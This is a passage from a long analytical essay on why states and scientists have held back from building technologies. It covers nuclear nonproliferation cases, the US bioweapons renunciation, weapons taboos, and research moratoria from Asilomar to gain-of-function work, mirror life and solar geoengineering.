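A prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain why two hostile states would limit battleships but not bombers, unless the two weapons have different payoffs. An assurance game allows an agreement once each side trusts the other enough, but it doesn't explain where that trust comes from. The race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues examine information, but they don't include the military disadvantage of revealing it. Coe and Vaynman's theory can explain why a state with no banned weapons might refuse inspectors, and why a new sensor might make a treaty possible between governments that are still just as hostile to each other.

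This weakens the claim that competition forces everyone to build. Rivals can hold back if each can detect cheating without exposing too much and is willing to respond when it finds any. A defender of the simple race model could reply that governments just gave up the weapons they valued least. To settle this, researchers would need more cases like the factory sensor, where the method of checking changed but the value of the weapon did not.

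## Judging weapons that states gave up or never built

If governments give up only the weapons they value least, disarmament is weak evidence that anyone can resist a tempting technology. Nuclear weapons are a harder case than most, since only one of the countries that built them has given them up. Yet they have spread far less than people feared in the 1960s. Some then predicted dozens of nuclear-armed states, as Levite recalls in *Never Say Never Again*, but there are nine today.

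### How many states turned back

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts some 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. One summary of the paper puts the number that launched a programme at 17, and another puts it at 16.

Researchers usually ask whether a state explored, pursued, acquired or possesses nuclear weapons, a scale that Gartzke and Kroenig call standard. It is hard to tell when exploring becomes pursuing, because governments keep this work secret. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, date a programme from the year the country's top leader authorised it. If that year is unknown, they use the year nuclear activity noticeably increased. They leave out Australia, which took part in a British project, and Egypt,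 which never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium.

Levite's longer list includes Canada, Italy, Norway and Switzerland among the countries that tried and gave up. Levite also counts Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons in 1991, as having had the bomb. Dates vary too. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke count it as a nuclear power only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly.

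These choices change the apparent rate of restraint. By Bleek's count, 21 of the 31 countries that explored the bomb (68%) never acquired it. If 17 launched a programme, only 7 of those (41%) stopped short of a weapon. Jo and Gartzke list 21 programmes, but Germany and Japan lost theirs through defeat in 1945, and war, sanctions and inspections ended Iraq's. Of the remaining 18 countries, seven stopped before they had a weapon and South Africa dismantled its weapons, so the rate of restraint is 44%.

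Two-thirds of the countries in Bleek's data that gave up on nuclear weapons did so before they launched a programme. That may mean it is easier not to start than to stop, or that many of them were never strongly tempted.

### Four reversals

The table compares four reversals, using Jo and Gartzke's dates for the programmes.

| | Sweden | South Africa | Argentina and Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
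| Programme | 1946–69 | 1971–90 | 1976–90 and 1978–90 | 1971–75 |
| Formal protection by a nuclear ally | No | No | None against each other | Yes |
| Had the threat faded? | Only a little | Yes | Yes, partly through their own talks | No |
| Political change at home | Split in the ruling party | New president, minority rule ending | End of military rule | None |
| Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 1991 | 1995 and 1998 | 1975 |

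Sweden's supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The government put off the decision and allowed only research on protection against nuclear attack, which also kept open the option of building a bomb. During the 1960s the armed forces lost interest, because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden had no formal ally, though some officers expected the Americans to help in a war. Cost and domestic politics explain Sweden's restraint better than any security guarantee.

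South Africa had its first weapon in 1979 and eventually built six. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, stopped production that November and, in February 1990, ordered the bombs dismantled. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the threat had receded. But white minority rule was ending too, and many observers suspect that the government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Both explanations predict a decision at about that time, so we can't tell them apart by the date.

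In Argentina, the timing points more clearly to domestic politics. The military government had secretly begun a uranium enrichment plant in 1978. Raúl Alfonsín, the civilian president who followed, cut the atomic energy commission's budget by 40% in 1984 and opened talks with Brazil. Brazil's armed forces also ran secret programmes until President Fernando Collor ended them in 1990. In November that year the two countries jointly renounced nuclear weapons, and in 1991 they set up an agency to inspect each other. This looks like a solved assurance game, in which each side could renounce the bomb once it could check that the other had done so.

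The political scientist Etel Solingen argued in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment have more reason to avoid the bomb. Argentina and Brazil were both deep in debt and needed foreign lenders. Regime type may also matter. Way and Weeks (2012) found a strong link between personalist rule, in which one leader faces few checks, and the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Romania fits this pattern, because its programme ended after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989.

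South Korea is the best evidence that alliances can lead states to give up nuclear weapons programs. President Park Chung-hee ordered work on a bomb in 1971, but his country ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after receiving American guarantees. The leader and the enemy were the same throughout, so a change in either cannot explain the decision. But the United States also threatened to reconsider the alliance and pressed for the cancellation of a French plant that would have separated plutonium, so reassurance was only part of the reason.

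Four reversals can't settle the question, because countries that kept going might have had the same advantages. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) rate each potential nuclear state, whether or not it built a bomb, on the threat it faced, its power relative to its enemies and the protection it had from allies. This comparison is fairer, but a researcher who already knows which states built the bomb may find it hard to rate the threats impartially.

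### The treaty or American protection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and the treaty supports their access to civilian nuclear technology.

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Argentina and Brazil joined years after they jointly renounced nuclear weapons, so membership can't have caused those three decisions. Membership did give South Africa a way to prove it had dismantled its bombs, because international inspectors could then examine its records and materials.

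Levite gives the United States most of the credit for nuclear restraint, for creating a political climate that encouraged countries to hold back. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Free Beacon opinion piece, argues that most American allies stopped short of a bomb because they expected the United States to defend them, and that Israel built one when American support was uncertain. It adds that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

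That count probably includes Israel, whose weapon Jo and Gartzke date to 1966, before the treaty existed. India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. Apart from the five recognised powers, no country has tested a nuclear weapon while it was a member. This is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems, because governments that want a bomb have good reason to stay out or leave.

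American protection is neither enough to prevent a state from building nuclear weapons nor always necessary. Britain and France built them although they belonged to NATO, and Sweden, Argentina and Brazil stopped without any comparable guarantee. Protection probably did more than the treaty in South Korea and Taiwan, where the United States had the most leverage. Even there the treaty helped, because its commitments and inspections gave Washington something definite to demand and a way to check compliance.

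The treaty's promise of civilian nuclear aid may have done harm. *Spreading Temptation* examines more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced a security threat. Even help limited to training scientists raised the odds. Governments planning a bomb might have sought aid for that reason, but the finding still counts against treating civilian aid as a harmless reward for restraint.

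The treaty's members meet every few years to review it. In May 2026 the review failed for the third time in a row, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February. Iran was still a member in October but insisted on continuing to enrich uranium, according to *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* (Zee News). The treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and Iran's parliament was debating withdrawal in November, according to *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026).

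### South Korea and Japan reconsider

South Korea is now a test of the critics' argument. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a cut in joint military exercises. He cited, among other things, how well he got on with Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, and Seoul's unwillingness to take part in the war against Iran, according to WYSO's *S. Korea stresses US alliance amid confusion over Trump drill cut* (2026). South Korea's foreign minister said officials in both governments had not known about the order beforehand, as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's social media posts could reshape Northeast Asia's security landscape, experts warn*.

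In a Gallup Korea poll later that month, 65% of South Koreans said their country should have its own nuclear weapons, and 30% disagreed (The Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). Among those who did not think North Korea might start a war, 58% were in favour, so fear of imminent attack can't fully explain the support.

A separate annual survey gives some support to the alliance theory. Backing for a South Korean bomb fell from 69.6% in 2022 to 58.5% in 2023, after the two governments announced measures to strengthen American nuclear protection. It rose to 71.4% a year later and was 69.1% in July 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026). The reassurance seems to have worked only briefly. The July survey came before Trump's order and asked a different question from Gallup's, so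 comparing the two can't show how the order affected public opinion.

Public support for a South Korean bomb hasn't become policy. President Lee Jae Myung ruled one out in June, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee calls denuclearization long-term goal, rules out Seoul’s nuclear armament*. He argued that it would bring severe sanctions on a country that depends on trade and might lead Japan and Taiwan to build their own. His first reason is close to Solingen's theory.

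Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, told a symposium in Seoul that stronger American protection was the "just right" choice between North Korean disarmament, which is out of reach for now, and a South Korean bomb. He favoured nuclear cruise missiles on American submarines. In *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, Sohn and Lee (2026) object that an option isn't right merely because it is in the middle. They ask why South Korea should have a smaller role than the European allies that would deliver American nuclear bombs in wartime.

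Japan's debate is narrower than the critics suggest. Its three non-nuclear principles are not to possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. In October Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that the wording on the principles in Japan's main security documents was open to discussion, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). By November the government was considering an exception to let nuclear weapons enter in an emergency, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The government had in mind a precedent concerning port calls by American ships. The exception would loosen the third principle but leave the ban on a Japanese bomb in place.

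### The United States gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, ended work on them except for defence and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He did not wait for any other country to agree. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War and could produce several kinds.

Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use. Germs act slowly, their effects depend on the weather, and they may infect the side that releases them. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear strike. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that American research might help poorer countries acquire a cheap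 weapon of mass destruction. Nixon had political reasons to give up the weapons as well. Protesters were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and an accident with nerve gas had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

Biological weapons had some military value. In the 1960s, trials over the Pacific suggested that one aircraft could spread germs over a very large area, and the heads of the armed forces wanted to keep the option. But Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were the least useful kind, and he gave them up completely. He kept lethal chemical weapons and promised only not to use them first.

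Nixon acted mainly for the sake of American security, so his decision probably fails AI Impacts' test, which requires restraint for other people's sake. It is still evidence against the claim that competition forces everyone to build. The United States was better off without these weapons whether or not its rival had them, and it has not resumed making them in more than fifty years.

### The Soviet Union signs and carries on

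The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and revealed much of the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin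 admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

One possible reason for the violation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind after touring the disused American sites in 1991. If most Soviet leaders reasoned as he did, this was an assurance game, and early inspections might have prevented the programme.

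The Soviet government may instead have wanted an advantage that the Americans had given up. Leading Soviet biologists had told it that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, and the secret expansion began just as a treaty was about to bind the United States. In that case, inspections would have helped only if someone had punished the cheating they exposed. Both motives probably played a part.

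The Soviet Union violated the convention, but the United States kept its promise even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak led it to suspect Soviet cheating. An unverified agreement can evidently hold for a state that doesn't want the weapon anyway, but it offers little protection against one that does. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets, another example of the transparency–security trade-off.

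### Weapons that never caught on

In October 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The US Army had already developed a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled that month, and a Chinese arms company was advertising a portable one for export. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for the ban, and officers disliked the thought of their own soldiers coming home blind. But governments gave up little by agreeing to the treaty, because their armies could still shoot an enemy soldier, dazzle him temporarily, or use lasers to aim weapons and disable sensors.

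Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American scientists considered them during the Second World War, and the US Army tested prototypes in Utah from 1949. The Soviet Union ran its own tests. Both countries lost interest in the 1950s. The material decayed in storage and endangered the people handling it, and making it took up reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium. In 1979 the two governments proposed a treaty against these weapons, but other countries never agreed to it. Both had dropped the weapons from their plans long before then, so a treaty can't explain why they gave them up.

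In 1954, Edward Teller presented the government's scientific advisers with a design for a ten-gigaton bomb, two hundred times as powerful as the largest ever tested. Isidor Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb five years earlier, called the idea an advertising stunt. The armed forces wanted lighter bombs and more of them, and hardly any target was large enough to need more than an ordinary hydrogen bomb.

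| Weapon | Who wanted it | What else did the job | How strong was the temptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Part of the US Army and a Chinese company | Guns, dazzling lasers, lasers against sensors | Modest |
| Radiological weapons | American and Soviet weapons scientists | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Real in the 1940s, weak by the late 1950s |
| Ten-gigaton bomb | Teller and his laboratory | Smaller hydrogen bombs | Weak outside the laboratory |

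These cases refute the literal claim that people build every weapon they can, but all three weapons had substitutes. Blinding lasers come closest to restraint for the sake of others, since two countries had working devices and campaigners objected on humanitarian grounds. But the armies that gave them up lost hardly anything.

### Taboo or fear of retaliation

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, which means that governments hold back because they fear retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence doesn't fully explain it. She thinks people came to regard nuclear weapons as abhorrent, and that leaders either share this feeling or expect political damage if they ignore it. In her account, most leaders eventually stop considering nuclear weapons an option.

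Richard Price made a similar argument in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Chemical weapons are not obviously crueller than high explosives, so he looked to history for the origin of their bad reputation. At the Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to fire shells designed to spread poisonous gas, before anyone had such shells. Governments broke that promise in the First World War, but the ban had already marked gas as a special kind of weapon, and campaigners could build on that afterwards.

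Both theories are mainly about the use of weapons. A taboo on using nuclear weapons has coexisted with huge arsenals, which held 12,241 warheads as of January 2025, according to a Stockholm institute's count reported by Geo News. A taboo on use can't by itself explain why a country doesn't build a weapon, though a government has less reason to build one it could never use.

The best way to separate a taboo from deterrence is to look at wars in which the enemy could not retaliate in kind. If deterrence alone explained restraint, governments would use the weapon in such wars whenever it would help. The United States fought North Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons, without using its own. That favours Tannenwald's explanation, the taboo, but a third possibility is that the weapons would not have helped much. Colin Powell, who led the American armed forces in the 1991 Gulf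 War, recalled a study that found it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one Iraqi armoured division.

Private records are therefore important. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would hardly have complained about the taboo if only Soviet retaliation had been holding them back. But in Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's 2017 survey experiment, a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save the lives of American soldiers. Either the taboo is weaker among the public than among officials, or it weakens quickly once people think a nuclear strike would work.

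The record on chemical weapons supports the norm theory less well. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China and Iraq used it in its war with Iran, and in each case the enemy had little or no ability to reply in kind. Germany and Britain could both have retaliated, and neither used gas against the other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Deterrence predicts this pattern well. But the United States did not use gas against Japanese island garrisons in 1945, when Japan could do little to retaliate and gas might have saved many American lives. The norm better explains that decision, since President Roosevelt had publicly condemned gas as inhumane and promised not to use it first.

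## Judging moratoria begun by scientists

Roosevelt could rule out using gas first because he commanded the forces that would have used it. Scientists who want to halt a line of research control only their own laboratories, so they have to persuade their competitors to stop too. The best-known attempt is the 1974–75 pause on recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms.

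### How biologists stopped and restarted gene splicing

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

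His restraint hardly slowed the field. In 1973 another of his students, John Morrow, joined Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in copying frog DNA inside bacteria. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that this was the kind of cloning experiment Mertz had been unable to do. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

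In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about work with other animal DNA. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated", and called for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an international meeting early the next year.

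Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed". No violation came to light, but the pause relied on trust, so some could have gone undetected.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, to end the general pause after seven months and let most of the work resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended four levels of precaution, matched to the estimated risk, from laboratory coats at the lowest to airlocks and showers at the highest. For riskier work, researchers would also use bacteria too weak to thrive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

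On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules, and most companies chose to follow them (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Congress considered several bills, including one for a total moratorium until somebody had assessed the risks, but passed none.

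The NIH soon loosened the rules, first in December 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, was by then proposing to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

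The pause in recombinant DNA experiments was restraint, because scientists gave up work they could have done and wanted to do, at some risk to their careers. It was also a step towards continuing the research. The letter's signatories asked for a delay until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and never proposed giving up the technology. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the participants had a stake in moving the science forward and in not leaving the rules to others. The pause is therefore good evidence that competing scientists can stop together for some months, but we can learn little from it about whether they would ever stop for good.

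Relaxing the rules quickly was consistent with sincere caution. The Asilomar participants had said that standards should start high and change as they learned more, and they chose measures they could reverse, as Collingridge recommended. Berg reports that hundreds of millions of experiments have since produced no documented hazard to public health.

### Who set the agenda

At the opening session Baltimore ruled out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but decided against it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the people who wrote the recommendations stood to gain most from lenient rules, and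 that they never considered the deliberate release of modified organisms. Farmers, consumers and governments fought over genetically modified crops for decades afterwards.

Berg replied that those uses were far off in 1975 and that the participants had only a few days to settle an urgent safety question. He also thought the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work. But in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Fredrickson, who had issued the guidelines as head of the NIH, described half a decade of recriminations after the meeting, with town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court.

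Berg's reply works better for human gene therapy than for patents, because the competition to own the results continued while scientists paused some experiments. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months into the pause, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. The university could not wait because the legal deadline was about to pass. According to Yi, Berg knew of the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

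That competition soon put pressure on the rules. Early in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone the insulin gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

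Boyer's company, Genentech, legally avoided the strict precautions for natural human DNA by building an artificial insulin gene, and it won the race in 1978. This evasion was useful because an artificial gene carried none of the unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA that the guidelines were meant to contain.

### Influenza and gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research here means work that makes a pathogen better able to cause disease or spread. In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to withhold details of studies on H5N1 bird flu, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the two teams that did the studies, joined other influenza researchers in a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of work. The Independent counted 39 signatories.

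The researchers who paused work on modified H5N1 flu viruses wanted time to explain its benefits and to let governments discuss the problem, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Nobody had to measure the risk before the pause could end. It was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, during which the journals published both disputed studies in full. When the researchers ended the pause in January 2013, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that *Nature* also regretted the lack of such an assessment.

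When the pledge ended, some researchers still could not resume their work because their funder's restrictions remained in place. Fouchier, in the Netherlands, planned to restart within weeks on work that the NIH did not fund, but Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, had to wait for new American funding rules.

The U.S. government imposed the next pause, after accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 and a campaign by worried scientists. On 17 October that year, it announced that it would withhold new funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects, seven of which later received exemptions. The pause was meant to last until officials had a new policy for funding decisions, which took more than three years. NIH lifted it in December 2017 (NIH, 2017).

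Under the new system, a committee at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed risky proposals before the government funded them. HHS lists only four such reviews. Two concerned projects covered by the pause, and officials had let those scientists spend the money on other work under the same grants. They therefore lost little from the pause, which probably helped it hold. But the government controlled only its own funding, so a laboratory funded by someone else could legally continue.

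In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy, but they took more than a year. The NIH announced the policy on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. Violators can lose eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026). Less clear-cut projects may still get funding after an independent body reviews them.

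Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and notes that it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Fourteen years after those scientists paused their work for 60 days, the US government has indefinitely stopped funding such experiments.

Other scientists are less happy with the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks its wording is so vague that it could prove too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which critics consider a poor target because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Limits on privately funded research would need an act of Congress.

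### Edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that later generations can inherit. In March 2015, a group that included Berg and Baltimore proposed a worldwide moratorium on it, according to Issues in Science and Technology. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy this way until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it, but the organisers had no power to stop anyone from doing so.

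In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Scientists almost everywhere condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

No rival rushed to follow He Jiankui, although the assurance game suggests that one defector can set off a race. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. One reason others held back is that He Jiankui was punished. Another is that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so the temptation to edit embryos was weak.

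In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, asked governments for a moratorium on heritable genome editing of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never agreed on a joint moratorium, but many had their own bans. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited the practice, a few with exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed it.

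Commercial interest has since grown. Three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and later that year an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. It said it would not attempt a pregnancy without good evidence of safety. Such a company can finance research that public funders refuse to fund, but American law has in effect blocked clinical trials of embryo editing since 2015, when Congress barred the drug regulator from reviewing applications for them.

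### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms and could, in theory, threaten all life on Earth. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including the American biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up her work towards one.

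Two months later, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting, and mirror life was one of the subjects they discussed, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms is prohibited research, so federal agencies can't fund it. As of September, no government had outlawed creating them, Huxiu reported, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research at this stage.

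The effort to prevent mirror bacteria comes closest of these to relinquishment, since its supporters have set no date for resuming the work. Restraint has been easy so far because nobody knows how to make a mirror bacterium and no company is waiting to sell one. It will be harder if making one becomes feasible, especially since mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs and the scientists don't want to stop research on those.

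### Research on dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring annual benefits of $1–10 trillion and cost $1–10 billion a year. Even the lowest estimated benefit is a hundred times the highest estimated cost, although the side effects remain very uncertain.

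Nobody has yet used solar geoengineering on a large scale, which is unsurprising because the worst effects of warming lie ahead. The restraint on research is harder to explain. For decades climate scientists informally treated the subject as taboo, partly because they feared that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2006 the Nobel prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay calling for research. AI Impacts, which credits a journal editor with breaking the taboo, says the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years.

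The taboo on outdoor solar geoengineering experiments proved stronger. Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles on the first flight. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and environmental groups objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. AI Impacts points out that opponents cite the lack of evidence on safety, yet researchers lack that evidence partly because opponents have blocked even small experiments. A moratorium can therefore last indefinitely if it requires proof of safety but forbids the tests needed to provide it.

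Private companies have been less patient. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but in January 2023 Mexico's government said it would ban such experiments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company that wants to sell solar geoengineering technology to governments, raised $60 million in 2025. The unilateralist's curse is a particular worry with solar geoengineering because one optimistic country could change the temperature for everyone.

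### What made pauses hold

| Pause | Who could do the work | Main funder | Commercial pressure | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small network of laboratories | NIH | Weak, then strong | A conference within months |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | A few influenza teams | Often the NIH | Weak | 60 days, then extended |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | 18 affected projects | US government | Weak | A new funding policy |
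| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | No single one | Growing | None in force |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet | No single one | Weak | None |
| Solar geoengineering | Many states and some companies | No single one | Growing | None |

The first three pauses held, under conditions that were favourable in nearly every respect. A pause is more likely to be broken the more laboratories it covers and the longer it lasts. If each laboratory independently had a 1% chance a year of breaking a pause, ten laboratories would all keep a seven-month pause 94% of the time, but fifty would all keep a ten-year pause less than 1% of the time.

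A shared funder probably mattered most, because it could make a moratorium a condition of employment even for scientists who had never agreed to it. This power was effective while commercial pressure was weak, but once investors were willing to pay, as at Genentech, scientists could work elsewhere. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work again, because later disputes involved more money and deeper ethical disagreements.

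A defined end also makes it easier for scientists to join a moratorium, because they risk little by stopping for 60 days. But it helps a dangerous technology return on schedule unless the moratorium's end depends on what people have learned about the risk.

Defectors have weakened some moratoria and strengthened others. Crutzen, an eminent insider, broke a rule against discussing solar geoengineering, and hundreds of colleagues soon felt free to discuss it too. He Jiankui and Make Sunsets had much less standing and went straight to action. China imprisoned He, and Mexico promised to ban solar geoengineering experiments. The harm in both cases was limited, which left time to tighten the rules. If the warnings about mirror life are right, the first successful defector could do damage that later rules would not undo.

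## Judging limits on civil and commercial technologies

The scientific pauses that held mostly involved work that wouldn't have made anyone much money. Governments have also limited technologies that companies were already selling or had spent heavily to develop, such as refrigerants, nuclear reactors and supersonic airliners. The reason to go ahead with these was profit or public benefit, and no government feared that a rival would defeat it in war if it held back.

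### How the ozone treaty enforces itself

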